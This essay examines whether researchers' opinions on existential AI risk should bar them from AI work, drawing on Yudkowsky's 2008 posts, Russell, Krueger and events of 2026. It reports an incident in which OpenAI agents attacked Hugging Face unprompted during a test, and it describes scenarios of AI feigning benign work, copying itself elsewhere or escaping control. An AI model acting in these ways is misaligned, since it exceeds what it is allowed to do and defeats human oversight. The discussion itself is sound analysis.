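# Views on existential AI risk as a test of who should work on AI

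## What is in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Researchers disagree widely about how large the risk is. They also disagree about what a colleague's opinion on it reveals about that colleague. Some hold that a researcher who dismisses the risk lacks the judgement the field needs. Others think this standard is unreasonable when the field's leading members disagree. Still others would rather keep out people who are frightened of AI, and some critics say that anyone who truly fears an AI catastrophe has a duty to stop building AI.

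### The worry and its vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means a system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Neither term has an agreed threshold, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) points out, so two people can disagree about whether the same model qualifies.

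Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A very capable system with other aims might kill people deliberately, because they stood in the way of a goal, or incidentally, as road builders pave over an anthill. The comparison comes from *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, a September 2026 blog post by Goedecke, who calls himself conflicted about the risk. He considers an engineered pathogen the most plausible route to catastrophe, followed by nuclear war. He argues that people might not switch the system off in time, because one clever enough to design a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to another data centre.

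Researchers often state their opinion as a p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. "Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks such a catastrophe likely, though worried people use it too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and he described its language as "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". In the same essay, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

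Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research is meant to make them less dangerous. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, do both.

Dismissal is the view that people who build AI don't need to pay attention to existential risk from it, whatever the reason for that view. A belief test is any rule or habit that admits or excludes people based on their opinion of the risk. It can be unwritten. An interviewer applies one by marking a candidate down for laughing at the subject or for raising it.

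### From Turing to the 2023 statement

The worry dates from the early years of computing. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that a machine able to learn "will in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that can design better machines sets off ever faster improvement.

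For decades these remarks had little effect on research. The field's founders had predicted human-level machines within a generation and were wrong. Researchers struggling to get a program to recognise a chair had little reason to plan for runaway success.

In the 2000s, the people discussing existential risk from AI were mostly a small circle around the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2008 its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was publishing papers on the destruction of humanity by superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a far larger audience with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he argued that a superintelligent system could have almost any final goal and would have reason to resist interference whatever that goal was. In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk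 and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter that asked for research on keeping AI safe and controllable. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that an intelligent machine has no built-in drive to preserve itself.

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. After that, it was hard to dismiss the worry as coming from outside the field. Some newspapers suspected the executives of seeking publicity, or rules that would suit their own companies.

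### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of laboratories asked for a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, a newer name for Good's loop. AI, he wrote, was now helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek terms with authoritarian states. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them.

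Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Donald Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". More than 1,000 employees of frontier labs also signed an open letter on pacing, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

The requests grew more specific in November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common ceiling on capability until laboratories can monitor their models better (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). On the same day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems; Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him saying that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. On 30 November Amodei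 (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation including speed limits on self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

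None of this produced agreement. In an interview on 1 October, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Fortune). Lifland (2026), by contrast, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

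Evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development was mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded on 5 November that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data. Later that month, OpenAI's researchers found only a small increase on a similar measure at their own company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports both findings and says that some former sceptics have partly changed their minds.

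### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about who should work on AI tend to slide between four claims, and the evidence for one is often useless for another.

One claim is that dismissing the risk shows poor judgement. Someone who cannot or will not see a grave danger in their own line of work may misjudge other dangers too. Not every personal attack on a sceptic makes this claim. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called the psychologist's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", accusing him of bad conduct in debate. Someone could deserve that accusation and still judge a laboratory's safety plan well.

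The opposite claim is that worrying about the risk shows poor judgement. LeCun, in the same interview, called Amodei "deluded". Someone who thinks the risk is modest but real can accept both claims, faulting both people who dismiss the risk and people who are certain of doom. Neither claim follows from the size of the risk alone, because a careful person can reach a wrong estimate from the evidence available at the time. METR's finding about Anthropic may be a reason to raise one's p(doom), but it is weak evidence that someone who doubted the danger in 2022 reasoned badly.

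The moral claim, that people who worry about AI should not build it, assumes that the worry is sincere. Landymore makes the claim as a joke, remarking of Altman's anxiety about the speed of AI, "if only there was someone who could do something about it". Amodei takes it seriously. He calls whether to work in the field at all a "haunting question", and answers that the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build the technology. A critic might think Amodei's judgement excellent and still want him to resign. Goedecke argues that the worried have spelled out their beliefs for two decades and have earned the right to be treated as sincere. His argument matters a good deal to the moral claim, but it does very little to show that the worried are right or that they reason well.

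The remaining claim is that some jobs need people with a particular view. Someone who searches a model for signs of deception has to think deception is possible, or the search will be half-hearted. Such work may call for a security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail or be made to fail before trusting it. Whether that habit requires any particular p(doom) is a separate question. A company might also want a convinced sceptic on a review panel, to make the others defend their assumptions. One can defend both kinds of appointment without deciding who is right about the risk of extinction.

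If people who dismiss existential risk lack the judgement to work on AI, and people who worry about it have a duty to leave, few people remain who may properly build advanced AI. That outcome would suit those who want development to stop. Aaron Scher of MIRI says of superintelligence that "we don't know how to do that safely", in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Anyone who wants the work to continue has to reject or soften one of these two claims.

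### Kinds of dismissal

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts sceptics into types, compares them with doubters of other scientific findings, and ends with ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. This approach assumes that the sceptics are mistaken, which a belief test would have to establish. It is more useful to ask how a person arrived at their view.

Some researchers have never considered the arguments about existential risk. They may work on medical imaging or machine translation and have picked up from colleagues the sense that the subject is silly. They have no reasoning on the subject to judge, and how serious that omission is depends on the job.

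Others have heard the case for existential risk and rejected it. By Alexander's account, Pinker answered his challenge with arguments that AI might not be so dangerous. Pinker later distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports hardly any publications that rigorously develop the case against existential risk, so it takes its three arguments from popular media. Such publications might be rare because the case is weak, or because academics seldom write papers about questions they think are pointless. The same paper cites Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with existential risk, and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, who said that the present problems of AI deserve full attention. A person can agree with Clegg without having any estimate of existential risk.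 Goedecke replies that people can worry about several risks at once.

Others dismiss existential risk because they think AGI is far off. On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied, according to NDTV, that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do untrained. But someone who expects AGI in 2060 may still want safety research to begin today. Similarly, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, denies that extinction will come by 2030 but says that AI carries many real risks.

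Finally, a person may think the problem can be solved through ordinary engineering. On this view, developers will fix dangerous behaviour as they fix other faults, because faulty products do not sell. Amodei can sound close to this view when he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and doubts that it will hold for systems beyond today's. But the choices Amodei has in mind include new laws, outside evaluators and deliberately slowing down, whereas a dismisser expects the problem to be solved without any of these.

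### What exclusion could mean

The claim that an opinion disqualifies someone is incomplete unless it specifies what they are disqualified from. The mildest consequence is that people don't believe them. Readers who discount a person's opinion can still check the argument and look for other reasons to trust the person. Superforecasters, for example, have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, which is a reason to hear them out.

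Refusing to hire people over their views on existential risk has more serious consequences for both sides, and it gives candidates a motive to pretend to agree. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of one of the company's responsible practices. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may name such practices because Anthropic looks for cultural fit.

Leading a project is different again, because a leader's judgement of danger affects everyone else on it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". Somebody had to decide that safety and security work was worth the loss. An engineer who maintains a data pipeline may never face such a decision, whatever they think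 about the risk of extinction.

The dispute also extends to people who oversee others' work. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI committee that governs the company's safety and security practices, and until this year he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if companies build AI as fast as they can. People who distrust overseers who dismiss the risk will think he is right for the role, while people who distrust overseers who fear it will think he has already made up his mind. The safeguards METR describes for its own evaluators address bias from ties to the laboratories, not from views on risk. METR takes no money from the laboratories, and it now requires staff to step aside from a review in circumstances like those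 of one co-author of the November report, who received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

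## The view that dismissing the risk shows a lack of judgement

People who distrust an overseer for dismissing existential risk need to explain why that opinion shows a fault in the person. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early and very blunt argument of this kind in September 2008, in two blog posts about the small group of researchers who then said they were building AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later argued more modestly that thinking about the consequences of success is an ordinary duty of the job.

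### The creationist at lunch

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls meeting a man at one of the first AGI conferences who headed a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and plenty of computing power. At lunch, Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology and discovered that the man was a creationist who rejected evolution because it contradicted the Bible. Yudkowsky writes that he then understood "on a gut level" that nobody has to pass a test before starting an AGI project.

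He argues that nobody can be expert enough on thinking to build an AGI, or expert enough at thinking to find the truth in a confused science, and still be a creationist "in this day and age". Expertise on thinking is knowledge of how minds work, and a creationist is wrong about where minds come from, since evolution produced the only general intelligence anyone had seen. Expertise at thinking is skill in weighing evidence, and there is so much evidence for evolution that anyone who rejects evolution has probably weighed the evidence badly.

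Yudkowsky considered the creationist an extreme example of something common. Many would-be AGI builders, he said, spoke with reverence of the spiritual. He rated most people at AGI conferences as above-average scientists who fell well short of the leading names in mainstream AI, and he thought the difficulty of the problem explained the gap. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had tried to build a general intelligence when nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, someone as able as Peter Norvig of Google could see the difficulty and chose other problems. In his view, the people who still declared that they were building AGI had, with some exceptions, failed to see it.

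Two days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that AGI researchers could easily imagine a rival beating them or their money running out, but he doubted that the prospect of killing everyone on Earth by mistake was as real to them. In the comments, he said that he had worked out a handful of basic problems that looked deadly to him, and that AGI builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those.

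Taken together, the posts and Yudkowsky's comments contain the following argument.

1. Building an AGI on purpose, rather than by luck, takes expert knowledge of how thinking works and great skill at finding the truth.
2. Nobody who has these could be a creationist today.
3. So a creationist cannot build an AGI on purpose.
4. (Here the subject changes from creationism to AI risk.) Making an AGI safe is part of working out how to build one, so anyone who understood the problem well enough to build an AGI would also grasp the basic ways it could go wrong.
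5. Many AGI builders press on without grasping them.
6. So those builders do not understand the problem well enough to build an AGI on purpose.

Yudkowsky does not set the steps out in this order, and he does not claim that dismissing AI risk is as plain an error as creationism. A reader who wants the creationist example to apply equally well to AI risk has to assume this. The assumption is easy to doubt, because a biologist can show a creationist fossils and genomes, while in 2008 Yudkowsky had only arguments to show someone who dismissed the danger of AGI.

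The conclusion is also limited to who could solve AGI. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky claimed a "sorting-hat vision", an ability to tell after a few minutes' chat that someone could not possibly contribute to progress. Yudkowsky replied that he had never denied they could contribute: "I said they couldn't have cracked it." A person who could not solve AGI alone may still be useful on a team, and a frontier laboratory hires people for teams. Yudkowsky does not propose excluding anyone in these two posts. His 2003 page on what a programmer of such a system would need, discussed below in connection with temperament, is much closer to a list of job requirements.

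He thought these researchers were dangerous only as a "mob", because they could learn from each other's partial successes. Natural selection had produced human intelligence without any understanding, by keeping its lucky successes, and a community of researchers might produce an AI the same way, with about as little control over the result. A commenter, James Miller, suspected that AGI would come from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google's search engine, and added that Google needed no precise theory to keep improving it.

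The language models of the 2020s fit these two predictions better than the picture of a lone expert on minds. Large organisations built them by scaling up and refining designs that many people had contributed to, and their makers still cannot fully explain how the models work. Since a group can build a powerful system that none of its members understands, the argument is a weaker reason not to worry about people who dismiss the risk, and it may even be a reason to care more about who is in the group.

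### Odd beliefs and able scientists

Yudkowsky expected someone to object that Isaac Newton was a Christian. He replied that Newton only had to invent what first-year undergraduates now learn. He said this reply was about as sensible as the objection, because both ignore how much knowledge has changed since Newton's time.

A commenter on *Above-Average AI Scientists* listed four people with "apparently irrational religious views" who had made major advances in philosophy or the theory of rationality: Thomas Bayes, Robert Aumann, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Bayes is a weak counterexample to Yudkowsky's argument because he died in 1761, almost a century before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The other three lived in the age of modern biology, but the commenter mentions only their religious views and does not say that any of them rejected evolution. Being religious is a much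 weaker sign of error about minds than believing that God created species separately.

The same commenter's example of Kary Mullis is harder to dismiss. Mullis won a Nobel Prize for developing the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, and he denied that HIV causes AIDS. His error was close to his own field and about a matter of life and death. A brilliant machine-learning researcher could likewise be that wrong about AI and still do excellent technical work.

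Mullis's case is evidence against inferring a lack of technical ability from a foolish opinion. But it supports the milder claim that people who dismiss the risk lack judgement, because he had great technical skill without sound judgement of danger. One reader in the thread admitted that as a teenager he had found Mullis's claims plausible, partly because they came from a Nobel laureate. Someone replied that intelligent people tend to argue well, so their unusual views sound more convincing than they should. A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it trusted its best engineer's view on safety because of that engineer's technical skill.

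Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who joined the discussion of both posts, rejected the second premise, that nobody with the expertise to build an AGI could be a creationist. Yudkowsky had challenged his critics to say whether someone could have the knowledge and intelligence to build a mind from scratch, reliably and alone, and still be a creationist. Goertzel was emphatic that someone could, because he considered understanding the mind separate from beliefs about the origin of the world. He allowed that creationists might have lower IQs on average, but thought the correlation too weak to settle an individual case when more specific information about the person was available.

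Yudkowsky seems to have followed the same rule, giving direct evidence of ability more weight than a hint of an odd belief. He had named Steve Omohundro as an exception among AGI researchers, and a commenter wrote that Omohundro's reference to "weird psi experiments" had shaken the commenter's faith in him. Yudkowsky evidently replied that Omohundro had once corrected a mistake of his about Gödel's theorem, and that he did not forget that sort of thing.

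Goertzel also doubted that Yudkowsky could measure the ability in question. Yudkowsky ranked people on levels, with the physicist E. T. Jaynes above himself and most AGI researchers below. Goertzel thought human intelligence was too varied to rank on a single scale. People may be good at proving theorems, designing software or planning biological experiments. Nobody knew how to build an AGI, so nobody knew which of these abilities would matter most. Yudkowsky might be giving high ratings to people who excelled at the kind of thinking he valued and overlooking those who excelled at other kinds.

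### Judging ability by conversation

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt, which Yudkowsky reports and calls correct. Yudkowsky had noticed that people with high reputations seemed visibly more intelligent when he talked to them. Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky might only be using the same cues as everyone else, including the people who had hired and promoted them, in which case his impressions would not show that the reputations were deserved. For example, if confident talkers impress everybody, Yudkowsky and a hedge fund will agree about who is clever, but both may be wrong.

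Yudkowsky answered that some of the qualities he was judging could not be faked. He had discussed mathematics with Omohundro and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, and neither could have bluffed his way through. He had also met socially awkward but mathematically gifted people whom hedge funds had not hired, and he did not rate them low. He accepted that Hanson's argument had force, but he would not give up his own judgement until someone offered a better standard.

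His main defence was that he needed to make only "gross distinctions", and to get them right most of the time. He said he was not choosing between 20 almost equally qualified candidates at a job interview. This is a fair answer to Goertzel and Hanson in the case of the creationist, because a test too crude to rank two good physicists can still identify someone who thinks the Earth is flat.

This argument is a poor defence of a belief test for AI jobs. A laboratory hiring researchers is comparing well-qualified people who differ in small ways, which is the case Yudkowsky set aside. Defending the test would also require showing that dismissing AI risk is a gross error. It may be one for someone who laughs at the subject without ever having looked at it, but that is much less clear for someone who has read the arguments and can say where they fail.

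### How clever a reckless person can be

Yudkowsky's chief example of bad judgement in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is himself. He drew up proposals for building an AI in 1997. By 2001 he had noticed the problem he called Friendly AI, an early name for alignment, but he did not stop. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people but does not wear a seat belt, because death does not seem like something that could happen to him. He did not see what his old proposals would have done until late 2002. He concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe.

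Yudkowsky's history suggests that any test based on stated opinion could pass someone reckless. In 2001 he would have agreed that AI could be dangerous, but by his own later account he was reckless. He did not feel that the danger was real enough to make him change his plans.

Yudkowsky moves from intelligence to AI risk in his reply to a commenter called Yvain. Yvain argued that an AI built with incomplete knowledge of safety would still be more likely to turn out well than one built by a competitor who had never considered safety. The sensible plan was therefore to study safety for as long as one could still build AI first. Since Yudkowsky seemed in no hurry, Yvain supposed that he must have great contempt for his competitors.

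Yudkowsky more or less confirmed this. He treated himself in 2000 as roughly the smartest and best-informed a person could be while still charging ahead, and himself in 2002 as the limit for someone trying to build a safe AI without enough precision. He thought anyone much smarter and better informed would see the problem and stop, and wrote that there was "an upper bound on how smart you can be, and still be that stupid". He hoped that nobody with enough intelligence and knowledge to succeed would stay reckless for long.

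Yudkowsky admitted that he was "generalizing from one data point", his own life. William_Quixote, who commented some years later, gave two reasons why other people's lives might go differently. First, intelligent people can have different values. Oil company executives, he suggested, are very capable and seem readier than most people to put others at risk. Second, a decent, intelligent person can work in an institution that rewards pressing on. He mentioned a story, for which he said he had no source, that some physicists on the Manhattan Project were not certain that the nuclear reaction would stop. If he is right, motives or pressure can make people reckless even when they understand the risk, so recklessness is weaker evidence of poor understanding than Yudkowsky supposed.

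Other readers thought that intelligence was the wrong thing to measure. A commenter named Phil proposed multiplying a person's intelligence by their precision, meaning the share of their answers that are good, and dividing by their own estimate of that precision. If two equally intelligent people are each right 60 per cent of the time, the one who estimates 60 per cent keeps their full intelligence score, while the one who estimates 90 per cent loses a third of it. Another reader pointed out that someone who is right 90 per cent of the time and knows it scores no better than an equally intelligent person who is right 60 per cent of the time and knows it. Phil conceded the problem but still held that overconfidence is a serious flaw in anyone who might build a superintelligence, and he thought Yudkowsky was very overconfident.

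*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a 2022 post on a forum for effective altruists, made the same charge against Yudkowsky based on his record of predictions. It grants that he has perhaps thought about AI risk more than anyone and that he developed many of the early arguments, but presents evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later said that a second version would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. A poor record would not make Yudkowsky's argument invalid, but it would be a reason not to rely on his judgement of other people's abilities. The creationist argument relies on that judgement once it moves from creationists to people whose errors are less obvious.

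### Arriving second

In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who helped found DeepMind two years later, objected to Yudkowsky's plan on practical grounds. He understood the plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer to solve than AGI, so whoever did the safety work first would be unlikely to build AGI first, and even an excellent theory of safety would then not make the first AGI safer.

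Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky denied that safety and AGI were separate tasks. He argued that making a machine do the right thing depended on how the whole system worked and could not be added at the end. He told Legg to ignore his rivals and the time pressure, because being short of time would not make the problem any easier.

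Legg was not persuaded, because Yudkowsky's group was only one small group among many, and it was working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He wrote that most AI researchers he spoke to about AGI safety "think the idea is nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. Given that, he would rather someone switched on a machine that would probably kill everyone than one that almost certainly would. His aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

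They disagreed about whether some safety work would bring some safety. Nesov thought the target was so small that a near miss was no better than a wild one, and he compared the problem to guessing a 150-bit key. Someone who knows 100 of the bits still faces 2⁵⁰ possibilities, about a quadrillion. Finding ten more reduces this to 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, a thousandfold improvement that still doesn't reveal the key. If safety is like this, Legg's plan gains almost nothing. A later commenter, Tim Tyler, thought it more sensible to expect a range of outcomes, some better than others. If he is right, Legg's plan could save a great many lives, and following Yudkowsky's advice to ignore how much time is left could waste that chance.

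Nesov conceded that a rival's AGI would kill even people committed to safety. He suggested persuading the leading project that the danger was real, so that it would let a safety team work on its design. Carl Shulman also commented that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless competitor is not always a mistake, but that people go wrong when they apply this reasoning in a biased way.

The exchange is awkward for anyone who wants to use opinions on AI risk to judge who is careful. Legg took the danger more seriously than most of his colleagues did, and he still thought it better to stay in the race to build AI. By 2023 his kind of view was no longer unusual. Goudarzi (2023) names Altman and Hassabis, whose companies were both trying to build AGI, among the signatories of that year's statement on extinction risk from AI. People can evidently know the arguments and still keep building AI.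 The charge of poor judgement better fits the people Legg described as finding the whole idea nuts, though in 2008 that charge would have covered most of the field.

### What if it works?

Stuart Russell argues that if AI researchers achieve their goal of building machines at least as intelligent as people, and do so with AI in its current form, the result could well be catastrophic. He makes this argument, which does not depend on ranking anyone's intelligence, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. According to *Human Compatible*, a superintelligent machine built this way would probably not fully reflect human values. An objective that leaves out something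 people care about does limited harm when the machine is weak, but could do enormous harm when the machine is more capable than people.

Engineers in other fields have to think about what happens if their projects succeed. Before anything is built, a bridge designer has to know what will happen when lorries drive across the bridge, and a reactor designer has to know how the operators will stop the reaction. By the same standard, a researcher trying to build AGI should be able to say what happens if it works.

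Russell's opponents answered that superintelligence was decades away. TechTalks' *Human Compatible* (2020), a review of Russell's book, mentions scientists who likened the concern to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Russell replies that making such machines safe may also take a long time, and that both periods are highly uncertain. Suppose AGI is between 15 and 60 years away and the safety research will take between 5 and 30 years. Researchers could then have as long as 55 years before they need to start, or they could already be 15 years late. Even someone who is confident that AGI is far off needs to estimate how long the safety research will take before concluding that it can wait.

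Russell is also hard to dismiss as an outsider. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) notes that he wrote the leading textbook on AI, and treats the book under review as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. His standing does not make him right, but it makes it hard to claim that only people ignorant of AI worry about it. He also does not want to shut research down. He thinks that economic pressure will keep progress going and that nobody knows in advance which ideas and equations to ban.

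This is the strongest version of the case because it assumes the least. It doesn't require a high p(doom), a comparison with creationists, or a judgement of a stranger over lunch. It does assume that success in building AGI is plausible enough to plan for and might cause serious harm. It also assumes that the person's work is meant to lead to AGI, so it applies much more clearly to the staff of a frontier laboratory than to someone who builds software to read X-rays.

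The engineering standard also leaves fewer people open to criticism than Yudkowsky's argument does. A researcher who has asked what happens if AGI works, and has concluded with reasons that people will stay in control, has met the standard. The bridge comparison is limited, though, because bridge designers can calculate loads with theories that generations of engineers have tested, and nobody has an equivalent theory for AGI. Legg's point that safety work needs a concrete design also applies here. It may be a good reason to leave some of the research until later, but it hardly justifies ridiculing the question.

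### Arguments that colleagues have not read

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thought that many AI researchers had not asked the question. In his *New Scientist* comment *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023), he tries to explain why so many of his colleagues played down the danger. Before 2012, he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. He knew the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying.

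After ten years in the field, Krueger had come to think that the main reasons researchers dismissed the risk were cultural and historical. By 2012, after repeated disappointments, most researchers had stopped asking "what if we succeed at replicating human intelligence?" and were working on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their fears science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers themselves often did not know the arguments.

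Krueger gives an example of what they were missing. He writes that plenty of people might choose to run an AI system that had a 99 per cent chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1 per cent chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. This challenges the common assumption that humans will stay in charge because AI systems are tools that humans use. With about eight billion people alive, that 1 per cent amounts to 80 million expected deaths, nearly all among people who had no say in the decision and would get none of the money. Someone can reject this argument, for instance by denying that a system could escape in that way, but they have to know the argument first.

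Krueger's evidence is his own experience, and he was arguing for a cause. A survey that asked AI researchers how familiar they were with safety concepts, covered in a later section, is a better guide to how common the ignorance is. Even where he is right, the ignorance shows a lack of diligence rather than ability, and an afternoon's reading might fix it. It is more serious in someone who decides whether a model is safe to release, because that person should already have done the reading. An interviewer could check by asking a candidate to give the best argument for existential risk and say where it goes wrong. Well-read sceptics would pass this test easily, but it might screen out people who believe in the danger only because their friends do.

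## The view that this sets an unreasonable bar

A belief test would turn away even a well-read sceptic who can explain where they think the case for existential risk fails. People who object to such tests need not think the sceptic is right. They can argue that someone may be wrong about AI risk and still have the abilities and traits the job needs. A mistaken forecast counts against someone's fitness only if they reached it in a way that would also lead to bad decisions at work.

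People on both sides tend to skip that condition. According to The Decoder, LeCun called Amodei, who warns of catastrophe while continuing to build AI, "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt". Hinton told the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk and Altman understand the risks but would rather have the money, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*. Both remarks are about character, so they don't help an employer judge an applicant who is honest, has thought about the question and holds the opposite view.

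### Three prizewinners

One objection to the bar is that it would have kept out people like Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on which today's models depend. They did much of that work between the 1980s and the early 2010s, when few computer scientists thought about whether AI could cause human extinction. A laboratory that hired only people who worried about this would have had almost no candidates.

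Hinton and Bengio changed their minds around the start of 2023. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. Bengio traces his change to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both signed the statement on extinction risk at the end of May. LeCun disagreed, and in June he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

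The three are no closer to agreement now. On 10 September 2026 the BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 per cent. He said that 10 per cent was not unreasonable, but that the risk was very hard to estimate because people had never before made anything that might be cleverer than themselves. 董 reports this answer in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, along with a blog post that Bengio published the next day. Bengio wrote that AI systems already had the hacking skills and persuasiveness to do serious harm, and that recent incidents showed them planning over days or weeks. In late November he warned of "huge dangers" in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LeCun told Forlini in October that he remained unworried.

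Someone who favours the bar can reply that the objection assumes building the field was good. Hinton is no longer sure it was. He told the Guardian that he was not a pessimist and that AI could bring a wonderful future, but also that people might have been better off never developing it. People who share that doubt are unlikely to mind that a belief test would have slowed the work.

A milder reply, which doesn't require regretting deep learning, is that an employer could ask whether a person's views change with the evidence. Hinton didn't worry while he believed dangerous AI was decades away, and he began to worry when he stopped believing that. He would have passed this test both before and after 2023.

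The prize settles very little, because two laureates against one is a tiny sample and LeCun himself has warned people against trusting eminent scientists outside their subject. In April 2026, during an argument about jobs, he told readers not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me" and to ask labour economists instead, according to Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei 'deluded'*. Questions about extinction are harder to refer to specialists, because no profession has studied extinction by AI for as long as economists have studied employment.

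### Ng and the planet Mars

Another objection is that nobody has settled whether AI poses an existential risk, so reasonable people may disagree about it. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, is a good test case for this objection because he has publicly explained his doubts for more than a decade.

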